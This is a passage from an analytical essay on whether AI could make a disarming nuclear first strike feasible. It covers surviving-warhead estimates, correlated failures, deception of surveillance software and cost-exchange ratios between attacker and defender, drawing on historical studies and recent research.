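Luisa Rodriguez, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, reached a very different conclusion in 2019. Rodriguez expected about 990 to 1,500 American warheads to survive a Russian first strike, and about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads to survive an American one. Rodriguez based these estimates on judgements about each leg of the triad, not on a simulation, and assumed that neither country would launch its silo missiles on warning.

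The table breaks down the Russian total. The figures for silos and mobile launchers follow from Rodriguez's percentages, and the last column adjusts the estimate for a surprise attack that catches the bombers unloaded and the mobile launchers in their garrisons.

| Russian warheads | Share surviving | Number surviving | Surviving a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On submarines | 10–100% | 40–430 | 40–430 |
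| On bombers | 60–100% | 280–470 | 0 |
| In silos | 1–25% | 4–110 | 4–110 |
| On mobile launchers | 50–90% | 120–220 | 0 |
| Total | | about 450–1,240 | about 45–540 |

Bombers make up more than half of Rodriguez's lower figure. Together with the mobile launchers, they account for much of the gap between Rodriguez's estimate and Lieber and Press's estimate of zero. The rest of the gap depends mostly on submarines. Lieber and Press assumed that all the submarines were in port, while Rodriguez assumed that at least a tenth of their warheads would survive. If even one submarine is at sea, carrying about 70 warheads, an otherwise perfect attack fails.

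All these calculations describe past forces. Lieber and Press thought Russia might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it has 324 launchers today. They counted 18 such missiles in China and doubted that within a decade China would have a force able to survive an American strike. China now has 475 launchers.

China's silo construction has greatly reduced an attacker's chance of destroying every silo. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter examined an American attack on China's 20 or so older silos, using ten Trident II missiles or 40 Minuteman IIIs. If the United States had found every silo, there was a 55 to 95 percent chance that no missile would survive, and it was virtually certain that no more than two would. This implies a 97.1 to 99.7 percent chance of destroying each silo. With the same chance against each of the 320 silos China has built since, the chance of destroying them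 all would be 44 percent at best and about one in 14,000 at worst.

### Retaliation that is uncertain but still deters

For decades, China's nuclear force might not have survived a first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three years. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

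Wu's earlier article explains how such a force could deter. Retaliation is assured only if some weapons would survive the worst case, an attack without warning on a force at its normal alert level. Wu lists four ways to ensure this: a very large arsenal, a quiet submarine always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile launchers that keep moving at random. A state that manages none of these can offer only uncertain retaliation, so it relies on the attacker's doubts. Wu calls this "first-strike uncertainty", a term from the political scientist Devin Hagerty.

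Wu does not put a number on how much doubt is enough to matter, but looks at when foreign leaders began to treat China as able to retaliate. They did so once its missiles could reach them and had some mobility and concealment. They did not wait for proof that the missiles worked, because they could seldom get it and had to plan for the worst. Chinese leaders applied a stricter standard because they knew how long it took before their crews could launch without outside help. Wu thinks this gap in perception helps keep the peace, because each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate.

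Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, said that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, although reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. By that rule of thumb, an attacker who was 94 percent sure of escaping retaliation should still hold back. But Healey was talking about whether the United States would choose to retaliate for an attack on Europe, not whether its weapons would survive.

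The historical evidence that uncertainty deters a first strike is suggestive at best. Nobody attacked China's nuclear forces, but the Soviet Union and the United States also had other reasons to avoid a war. China's leaders no longer seem content to rely on an attacker's uncertainty. Sauer predicted in 2007 that neither China nor Russia would do much to close the gap with the United States, because a few surviving weapons were enough to deter an attack. China had an estimated 80 to 130 warheads then and has about 620 now.

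### What Kennedy did with favourable odds

The United States faced this decision during the Berlin crisis of 1961, with much better odds than it would have today. American intelligence concluded during the crisis that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. That September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, wrote a memorandum on a small surprise attack as an alternative to the official war plan, which would have devastated the whole communist bloc. His version had 88 aiming points, nearly all bomber bases and missile sites.

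Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of substantial success. But nobody could say how many Soviet weapons would survive, and estimates of American deaths ran from a few million to more than ten million. Thomas Power, the general in charge of the American bombers, warned Kennedy that the Soviet Union might have many more missiles than the photographs showed. The warning was wrong, but Kennedy could not be sure of that, and he never ordered the attack.

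By 1963 the uncertainty no longer mattered much. The United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but even the favourable estimates of American losses were terrible. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that studied the likely results of a nuclear war, reported to Kennedy on 12 September. According to the official record, Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson, who presented the study, said they would. McNamara added that no surprise attack could keep American deaths below 30 million.

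In both years Kennedy cared more about what the Soviet Union would have left than about how much the attack would destroy. But this describes only one president, who did not believe a Soviet attack was about to begin.

### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think leaders would be just as cautious about a first strike planned with AI. According to the published summary of their interview (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*), even a 95 percent effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged, because the remaining 5 percent of the arsenal could still do enormous damage. China has about 500 warheads for its long-range forces, so 25 would survive such a strike, well above Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold of ten, before any missile defence.

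Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that an attacker cannot test a first strike in advance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure, including ones it had never encountered, and then fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

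An attacker would have no realistic rehearsals of the whole strike. Even if it could hold 20 and all went perfectly, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 14 percent. To lower that figure to 1 percent at the same confidence level, it would need 299 rehearsals without a single failure.

The attacker can test parts of the plan by firing missiles at a test range and trying to track its own submarines. It can also predict where each enemy submarine is and check the prediction when the boat returns to port. A year of correct predictions would be strong evidence that the tracking works, and would weaken the argument that the attack can't be tested. But the record would cover only peacetime patrols by crews who did not know that anyone was following them. It would not show how crews would act in a crisis, or whether the whole attack would work.

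Many academics consider a partly successful first strike worthless, but Winter-Levy acknowledges that not everyone agrees. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country would accept as a political question that technology cannot settle.

### When a leader might accept worse odds

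So far, the leader's alternative to attacking has been peace. A leader who expects to be attacked must instead choose, as Glaser and Fetter describe it, between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a retaliatory second strike. Retaliation that would deter almost anyone in peacetime might then seem less bad than being struck first.

In a memorandum, Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara, considered a first strike combined with missile defences that would cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. He wrote that the Soviets would then "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this is probably wrong. They ask what a president would do if it risked 10 to 40 million lives but not if it risked 120 million.

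One answer is to strike first when war already seems likely. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. A leader who cares only about the expected number of deaths at home would strike first if:

deaths after striking first < *q* × deaths if the enemy strikes first

With Clifford's figures, the leader would strike if *q* was above 8 percent in the better case (10 divided by 120) or 33 percent in the worse one (40 divided by 120). The strike would not come close to disarming the enemy in either case. The leader would have given up on avoiding retaliation and would be trying to limit the damage.

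General Power reasoned this way when he told Kennedy in 1961 that if a nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. But the calculation depends on *q*, which a leader can only guess at, and a false alarm or a misread exercise could raise the guess from 1 percent to 40 percent. It also leaves out foreign deaths and the option of backing down, which Glaser and Fetter say the United States should be prepared to take in some crises.

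A leader might also strike for fear of losing a technological race. If a rival seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, waiting could look as dangerous as an expected attack. Winter-Levy doubts that many leaders would see it this way, because they know what a nuclear war would look like and have little idea what losing such a race would mean.

By the time a leader had the strongest reason to accept poor odds, the enemy would probably have dispersed its forces, so the odds would usually be at their worst. Glaser and Fetter point out that this creates pressure to act early in a crisis, while a strike could still limit damage. The most dangerous period may therefore be the first few days, when a leader has begun to expect war but most of the enemy's weapons are still at their bases.

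## Whether successes and failures come together or separately

If each of five requirements has a 0.9 chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 0.59 only if they are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another. In a real attack it often would. A victim who gets an early warning can send submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons at the same time, so an attacker who loses surprise may fail at several tasks together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event makes several parts of a plan fail at once.

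### The range around 0.59

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five requirements, its chance of meeting all five depends on how often the failures coincide. If they always coincide, the attacker meets all five 90 percent of the time. If no two ever coincide, each requirement fails in a different 10 percent of cases, so the attacker meets all five only 50 percent of the time. An analyst who knows only the five separate chances can therefore put the combined chance anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

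The chance of meeting every requirement is at least one minus the sum of the individual failure chances, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the chance of meeting the hardest requirement.

| Chance of meeting each of five | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.99 |

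Except in the first row, the figure that assumes independence is close to the bottom of the range. Multiplying the separate probabilities therefore understates the attacker's chances if successes tend to occur together, but overstates them if one task interferes with another. For example, warheads fired at roads to catch mobile launchers are not available for silos, and a crisis that lets the attacker prepare openly also gives the victim a reason to disperse its forces.

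### One bad day in ten

The same effect appears among weapons of one kind. In the earlier case of 400 launchers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survive is 67 percent if failures are independent.

Now suppose that the failure rate depends on something all the attacks share, such as whether the tracking software can cope with the victim's camouflage. Nine times in ten it can, and the failure rate is 0.01 percent. One time in ten it cannot, and the rate is 0.91 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, but:

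chance of no survivors = 0.9 × 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9909⁴⁰⁰ = 0.87

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no survivors | 67% | 87% |
| Average number of survivors when any survive | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Chance of five or more survivors | one in 17,000 | 3% |

The shared cause improves the attacker's odds of complete success because it concentrates the failures in fewer cases, but it also makes those cases worse. A leader who could not accept the loss of even one city would prefer the odds in the second column, while one who mainly feared losing five might prefer those in the first.

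This comparison keeps the average failure rate the same, which may overstate the attacker's chances. If the attacker had tested its software only against camouflage it could handle, it would have measured a failure rate of 0.01 percent and expected a 96 percent chance of success, when the true chance was 87 percent. A shared flaw may be better for the attacker than scattered failures if the attacker has allowed for it, but an unnoticed flaw makes the chance of success lower than the attacker expects.

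### One trial instead of thousands

Bunn and Tsipis made this argument about missiles in 1983. Most aiming errors are random, so some warheads land long and others short. But some errors push many warheads the same way, which moves their average point of impact away from the target. The distance between the two is called the bias. If an attacker's map puts one silo 20 metres south of its true position, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos too. Missiles launched from the same area also share errors in the attacker's model of the Earth's gravity, and warheads falling on the same missile field meet the same winds.

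With 2,000 warheads, random errors almost cancel out. If an attack has a 72 percent chance of destroying each of 1,000 silos independently, the number destroyed will be within about 30 of 720 in 19 cases out of 20. An error common to the whole force does not cancel out, because it is drawn only once for the entire attack. Bunn and Tsipis compared this to rolling two dice once, when a two or a twelve is quite possible.

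Their results for two warheads per silo were as follows, with the bias converted to metres.

| Bias | Other estimates correct | Other estimates too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% destroyed | 45% destroyed |
| About 90 metres | 70% | 43% |
| About 185 metres | 62% | 38% |
| About 280 metres | 50% | 31% |

A small aiming error shared by all the missiles hardly matters if they carry nuclear warheads, because a half-megaton warhead can miss a silo by 300 metres and still destroy it. Conventional missiles must land much closer, so a shared error of ten metres would make most of them fail.

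Peacetime tests can remove most of the bias that comes from the guidance system itself. They help less with errors from gravity, because a flight across the Pacific does not measure gravity along a wartime route, and they cannot reproduce the weather over the enemy's silos. Tests sometimes catch a shared flaw. The first three tests of the warhead for the American Mark 12A re-entry vehicle produced considerably smaller explosions than its designers had predicted, so they had to change a design that would have made every copy too weak.

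### What the parts of a strike have in common

AI would add new shared causes to these. The table lists the main new ones and some older ones that an AI-assisted strike would still depend on.

| Shared factor | How it could help against several legs | How it could fail against several legs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Launchers are in garrison, bombers unloaded and many submarines in port | A leaked plan or early warning lets the victim disperse them all | Strong: peacetime postures are well documented |
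| Radar satellites | One constellation could follow launchers and look for submarine wakes | Losing the satellites ends both searches | Fair for launchers, conjecture for submarines |
| Software that combines sensor data | Similar methods could sift radar, sonar and intercepted messages | One deception or corrupted data set misleads several searches | Shared errors are documented, but in civilian models |
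| Cyber access to the command network | Delaying launch orders gives more time against every leg | The victim finds the intrusion and raises its alert level | Conjecture |
| Cheaper production | The attacker builds satellites, interceptors and missiles at the same time | A design flaw appears in every copy | Conjecture on cost; shared design flaws are documented |
| Estimate of the arsenal | One good spy could reveal several kinds of deployment | One wrong assumption leaves targets off several lists | Strong for failure: past estimates were badly wrong |

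Surprise is probably the most important shared cause of success or failure. Suppose an attacker keeps surprise 80 percent of the time, and its chance of succeeding at each of five tasks is 0.98 with surprise and 0.58 without it. The average chance of success for each task is 0.9. If the tasks were independent, the chance of succeeding at all five would be about 0.59, but because they all depend on surprise, it is about 0.74.

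The attacker may also be able to check whether it still has surprise, and call off the strike if it sees launchers leaving their garrisons. If it could always tell when it had lost surprise, it would attack only when its chance of success was 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 percent. It should worry most about shared causes of failure that it cannot see beforehand, such as a model that the victim has already learned to deceive or a tunnel missing from every map.

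Missile defence is meant to make up for a strike that goes wrong, but it does so badly if the same event spoils both the strike and the defence. In the earlier case of 400 single-warhead launchers, 1 percent survive and 20 percent of the launched warheads get through, so 0.8 arrive on average. Suppose the strike and the defence rely on the same satellites, and the victim disables them one time in 20. While the satellites work, 0.5 percent of the launchers survive and 17 percent of their warheads get through. Without the satellites, the figures are 10.5 and 77 percent. The survival and penetration rates still average 1 and 20 percent, and the chance that nothing arrives rises from 45 to 68 percent. But when the satellites fail, about 32 warheads arrive on average, which raises the average number arriving overall from 0.8 to 1.9.

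### Deceiving the recognition software

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help military deception more than surveillance. He envisions "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's argument with the view of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that a race to superintelligence could open windows for a disarming strike.

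Deception can turn separate errors into a shared one. Software with a 99 percent chance of detecting each of 132 launchers finds them all only about one time in four if its errors are independent, but 99 percent of the time if it always finds either all of them or none. That is much better for the attacker if the 1 percent failure rate holds, but the victim will look for camouflage that defeats the software and put it on every launcher. The failure rate measured in ordinary conditions is then of very little use for predicting whether the software will find them.

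Experiments show that such deception is possible but unreliable. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns to fool a vehicle detector whose inner workings they knew, then printed them and laid them on car roofs. Seen from about 40 metres up, the patterns cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its usual level. From a drone at 60 metres, confidence ranged from 21 to 75 percent of that level. Patterns placed around the car worked best in simulation but much less well in real photographs.

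Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set stricter conditions, allowing only colours a particular printer could produce and comparing each pattern with a control decal of the same size. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, their pattern spoiled one program's outline of the vehicle in 69 percent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in under 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Against software that draws boxes around vehicles, the pattern did at most 2.6 percentage points better than the control. A test with printed decals found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the modest effect the simulation predicted.

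Fine detail blurs when the camera is higher. A two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide at the resolution Shrestha and colleagues used, but it would be only eight pixels wide in a satellite image with 25-centimetre pixels. A missile launcher has room for a much larger pattern, but nobody has published a test of such a pattern against a military satellite.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that radar images contain so little information about the target that recognition software relies too heavily on the background, and presents a way of warping images to exploit this. If an attacker's software had learned to recognise launchers partly by the forest roads around them, parking the launchers somewhere unusual might hide many of them at once. That is only a guess about military software, but moving the launchers would be easy for a defender to try.

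Adding a second kind of sensor makes deception harder, but the two can still fail together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled both the cameras and the laser sensors in self-driving systems. Those objects were on a road near the sensors, so the result doesn't show that a single deception could fool both a radar satellite and a spy who has seen the launcher leave its base.

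The victim would also have trouble testing its deception. Woo and Lee could adjust their patterns against the detector they meant to fool, but a government would not have its enemy's secret software. Neither side could be sure whether the deception would work.

### Checking one model with another

An attacker might have a second AI model check the first, but *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deception built for one model can carry over to others. The researchers used stand-in models to alter aerial and satellite images. The alterations steered other models towards a wrong description that the researchers had chosen, even though they had no inside access to those models. To use this method, a defender would first have to break into the attacker's data, because it requires changing the image file itself.

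Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is deceiving them. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

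Even so, when Ron and colleagues took a vote among three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures. But a vote cannot correct an error in the instructions that every version follows. In a first strike, the equivalent error would be a wrong belief about how many launchers the enemy has or what they look like.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made closely matching errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would be a problem for an attacker relying on the best ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*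 (2026) finds that agreement beyond what independent models would show can almost vanish if the analyst defines independence differently, for instance by allowing for questions that are hard for every model. This hardly matters to an attacker, because a launcher that every model misses survives whatever the reason for the shared error.

### Does a general lead in AI change the argument?

If AI makes every requirement cheaper to meet, as Pimpale expects, treating them separately is misleading, because a leading state could run several huge military projects at once, each aimed at a different requirement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists at least three ways AI could undermine deterrence, including fast autonomous weapons and better intelligence on where missiles and submarines are. A slow defender would also make successes against different legs more likely to come together. Generous and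 colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, so a state that fell behind might be unable to repair any leg in time.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of gaining a very large lead in AI. With the lead, it has a 90 percent chance of mastering each of five capabilities, and without it only 5 percent. The overall chance of mastering any one capability is then 22 percent. Multiplying that chance across all five gives about one in 1,900, but the true chance of mastering all five is about 12 percent. Anyone who dismisses the danger by multiplying small probabilities for each leg could underestimate it by a factor of more than 200.

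But the leader deciding whether to attack would already know whether the state had the lead. Even with the lead, the chance of having mastered all five is only 59 percent in this example, and the strike itself would then have to succeed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. The objection is therefore a good reason to take the long-term danger seriously, but a much weaker reason to think that an attacker would be confident.

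Different physical limits also apply to each leg, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss in their interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar can detect a truck but cannot penetrate seawater, so radar satellites would be far better at finding mobile launchers than at finding submarines. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct hit, so better intelligence might not help the attacker destroy them.

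These limits would also make progress uneven. Pimpale's longer study points out that once AI has sped up the thinking, a project can go no faster than its experiments, an example of Amdahl's law. If design and analysis take 70 percent of the time in one project and AI makes them instantaneous, the project finishes 3.3 times as fast. If they take 30 percent in another, which spends the rest of its time on trials at sea, it finishes only 1.4 times as fast, and the attacker isn't ready until the slower project is done.

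AI has improved at a roughly similar rate in many kinds of intellectual work, which is good evidence for the first step in Pimpale's argument. The next step, that better engineering would bring success against silos, trucks and submarines at the same time, is still conjecture.

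## The cost of attacking a force compared with the cost of protecting it

An attacker that can destroy a force today may not be able to do so in five years, because the victim can keep adding silos, decoys and warheads. The cost-exchange ratio, as used here, is what the attacker must spend to cancel an addition to the force, divided by what the victim spends on that addition. If the victim adds a missile for $50 million and the attacker must spend $150 million to cancel it, the ratio is 3:1, which favours the victim.

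The ratio applies only to the next missile or silo, so it does not show who can afford the whole contest. At 3:1, an attacker with $300 billion to spend can beat a victim with $50 billion, because cancelling everything the victim buys costs only $150 billion. Fixed costs also matter. A constellation of radar satellites costs billions of dollars before it tracks one launcher, but tracking 500 launchers costs little more than tracking 100.

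### Glenn Kent's study of 1964

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an air force general in the Pentagon's research office, led a study of how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. It compared fallout shelters, missile and bomber defences, submarine hunting and strikes on Soviet missile sites. Kent's team divided the money among these measures so that the last dollar spent on each saved the same number of people.

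An earlier paper from the same office, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), put the cost of a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. The table shows the cost of offsetting one more missile with city defences alone, then the cost ratios if the United States also struck Soviet missile sites.

| American industry surviving | City defences alone | With strikes, three missiles per site | With strikes, one missile per site |
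|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million (3:1) | 0.9:1 | 1.8:1 |
| 60% | $140 million (6:1) | 0.9:1 | 2:1 |
| 70% | $260 million (10:1) | 0.9:1 | 3:1 |
| 80% | $500 million (20:1) | not given | not given |

City defences alone were poor value for money, and the value got worse the more they had to save. Striking the missile sites helped a great deal, but the Soviet Union could undo much of the gain by spreading its missiles out. The paper also assumed that 250 Soviet missiles were on submarines or in unknown places, where no strike could reach them. Including the cost of defending against these missiles raised the overall ratio at 70 percent survival to between 3.3:1 and 4.3:1.

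Kent's full study, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), reached a more hopeful conclusion, that 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet second strike if the two countries spent equal amounts. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalled that the published ratios of American to Soviet spending were 0.8:1 for 70 percent survival and 1.7:1 for 90 percent. He thought these were too low because they relied on the official exchange rate for the rouble, and put the true ratios at about 2:1 and 6:1. But the 1964 study says it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, so the reason for his correction is unclear.

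Robert McNamara saw the higher figures and concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race. He noted that even if 70 percent of the population survived, critics would point to the 60 million dead. He instead proposed negotiating a treaty to limit nationwide defences. A disarming strike would need much better results than any in Kent's study, where even 90 percent survival meant about 21 million deaths.

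### Paul Nitze's test for missile defence

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set three conditions for the missile defences Reagan wanted to build. They had to work, survive an attack and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that an addition to the defence had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) describes the test as a political manoeuvre as well. Some officials hoped that ambitious defences would block arms control agreements, and those defences could not pass the test.

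Reagan confirmed the conditions in *National Security Decision Directive 261*, although a State Department record notes that Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was never enthusiastic about the cost condition. Supporters of missile defence argued that new technology would change the cost ratio. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* made this case and dismissed as extreme a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system.

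Interceptors in orbit would still fail Nitze's test if they had to work alone. On the lowest estimate in the section on interception, cancelling one more Chinese silo missile takes 248 interceptors at about $4.3 million each including launch, or $1.1 billion. *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces* (Evans and Schwalbe, 2017) puts the cost of keeping an American silo force until 2050 at $15 billion to more than $100 billion. Spread over 400 missiles, that is about $38 million to $250 million each. Using this as a rough guide to the price of a Chinese missile, the interceptors would cost about 4 to 28 times as much as the missile they cancel. China may pay less, and the next missile should cost less than the average one, both of which would raise the ratio.

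A first strike makes this ratio much better for the attacker. If the strike destroys 95 percent of the silo missiles, each silo missile the victim adds increases the number of survivors by only 0.05 on average. The attacker then needs about 12 more interceptors, for some $53 million, plus the warheads to attack the new silo. Nitze's test is therefore too pessimistic about a defence that only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. However, this saving does not apply to missiles on a submarine that the strike misses.

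### The price to attack

Evans and Schwalbe, analysts at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, measure the cost of attacking silos in warheads, which they call the "price to attack". In their example, each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo and the attacker wants no more than 20 silos to survive. For a force of 400, the arithmetic is:

1. One warhead at each silo uses 400 and leaves 120 silos on average.
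2. A second at each uses another 400 and leaves 36.
3. A third warhead has only a 9 percent chance of finding its silo intact, so it destroys 0.063 silos on average. Destroying 16 more silos takes 254 warheads.

The attack would take 1,054 warheads in total, and an average of 20 silos would survive it. More than 20 would survive in nearly half of such attacks. By the same method, a 90 percent chance of destroying every silo would take almost 2,800 warheads, even if the warheads never interfered with one another.

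| Silos | Warheads needed to leave 20, at 70% | Extra warheads for the next silo, at 70% | Warheads needed to leave 20, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 | 2.4 | 89 |
| 200 | 391 | 2.4 | 200 |
| 400 | 1,054 | 3.4 | 623 |
| 800 | 2,485 | 4.4 | 1,467 |

If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, attacking eight times as many silos takes 17 times as many warheads, because the 20 silos allowed to survive become a smaller share of the force. The victim's costs rise more slowly. In a later version of the study, Evans and Schwalbe (2018) point out that developing a missile and test-firing it every year costs about the same however many the owner deploys.

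Better accuracy helps the attacker against every silo at once. Raising each warhead's kill probability from 70 to 90 percent cuts the number of warheads needed to attack 400 silos by about 40 percent. An attacker whose warheads have a 70 percent kill probability could need even fewer, about 543, if it checked which silos had survived before firing again, but the checking would give the victim time to launch.

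### Many shelters for each missile

A state can also make its missiles more expensive to attack by building more shelters than it has missiles. In the 1970s American planners feared that their missile silos were vulnerable. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, recounts that he proposed a "proliferation of low-cost shelters", with a smaller number of launchers moving among them at random. In 1979 the Carter administration adopted a plan of this kind for the new MX missile, with 200 missiles to be hidden among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Reagan cancelled it in 1981.

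Suppose each warhead had a 70 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. Firing one warhead at each of the 4,600 shelters would leave 60 of the 200 missiles on average. Leaving only 20 would take about 9,000 warheads, or 391 if the attacker knew which shelters were occupied.

The plan therefore depended on secrecy. Evans and Schwalbe calculate that the number of warheads needed for an attack rises in proportion to the number of shelters, but if the enemy can find the missiles, it may need fewer warheads than it would against the same number of harder silos. A sensor that could detect a missile through a shelter roof, or one well-placed spy, would make 4,400 empty shelters useless. Evans and Schwalbe set the idea aside partly because New START would have counted every shelter as a launcher, an obstacle that disappeared when the treaty expired. China may already be doing something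 similar with its new silos, many of which may be empty.

### Measures and countermeasures for each leg

The table compares what each side might buy next. It uses prices and quantities from earlier sections where they exist.

| Attacker buys | Victim replies with | Known costs | Missing costs | Likely advantage at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads to hit silos | More silos | Two to four warheads per added silo | A warhead, an empty silo | Victim, but less so as accuracy improves |
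| Radar satellites to track launchers | More launchers, decoys or covers | $10–21 billion for about 2,100 small satellites | A launcher, a decoy | Attacker against more launchers, victim if decoys work |
| Drones to follow submarines | Quieter boats, decoys, more patrols | About 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometres | A drone, an extra patrol | Probably victim |
| Interceptors in orbit | More missiles | About $1.1 billion to cancel a missile costing $38–250 million | The price of a Chinese missile | Victim, unless a first strike destroys most missiles |

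The judgement about drones is based on the enormous number required, because both prices are missing. A new class of quiet submarines is also very expensive, so the victim's advantage comes mainly from decoys and from using the submarines it already has.

Decoys can be worth buying even if they are not especially cheap, because an attacker who assigns eight warheads to each moving target would use 160 on 20 convincing decoys.

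### Could AI reverse the ratio?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only the attacker benefits, it could spend less on countering the victim's weapons than the victim spends on building them. In a longer study, Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

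Pimpale illustrates the reversal with a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. It would also lower the estimate for orbital interceptors from $1.1 billion to about $110 million per missile, so the ratio would fall to between 0.4:1 and 3:1. That would make the contest close without clearly reversing it, although the attacker would gain much more if its first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles.

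Pimpale used the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to examine how much of their cost is intellectual work. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production and launch the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

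Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of the parts a company buys includes their makers' research costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars, mostly because the cost of research and testing is spread over very few units. But an attacker building 100,000 interceptors would spread that cost over many more units even without AI, so much of the saving would come from mass production, which any rich state can attempt.

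AI is well ahead of Pimpale's forecast for software. The longer study forecast that AI would complete programming tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but today's models already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pimpale considered AI much weaker at designing physical objects, though likely to improve quickly with better training data.

Even if interceptors could be designed faster, they would still have to be launched. Putting 100,000 of them into orbit would take 4,100 Falcon 9 launches, which is 16 a week for five years or 39 a week for two. Larger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but someone would still have to build and test them. Launching an interceptor also costs more than building it, so the total cost cannot fall tenfold unless launches become far cheaper.

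**Does the victim get similar AI?** Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If that gap stayed the same, China would match the AI the United States started with long before even a two-year project was finished. Pimpale thinks the gap could widen, because AI can speed up its own development and governments may guard their secrets better. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

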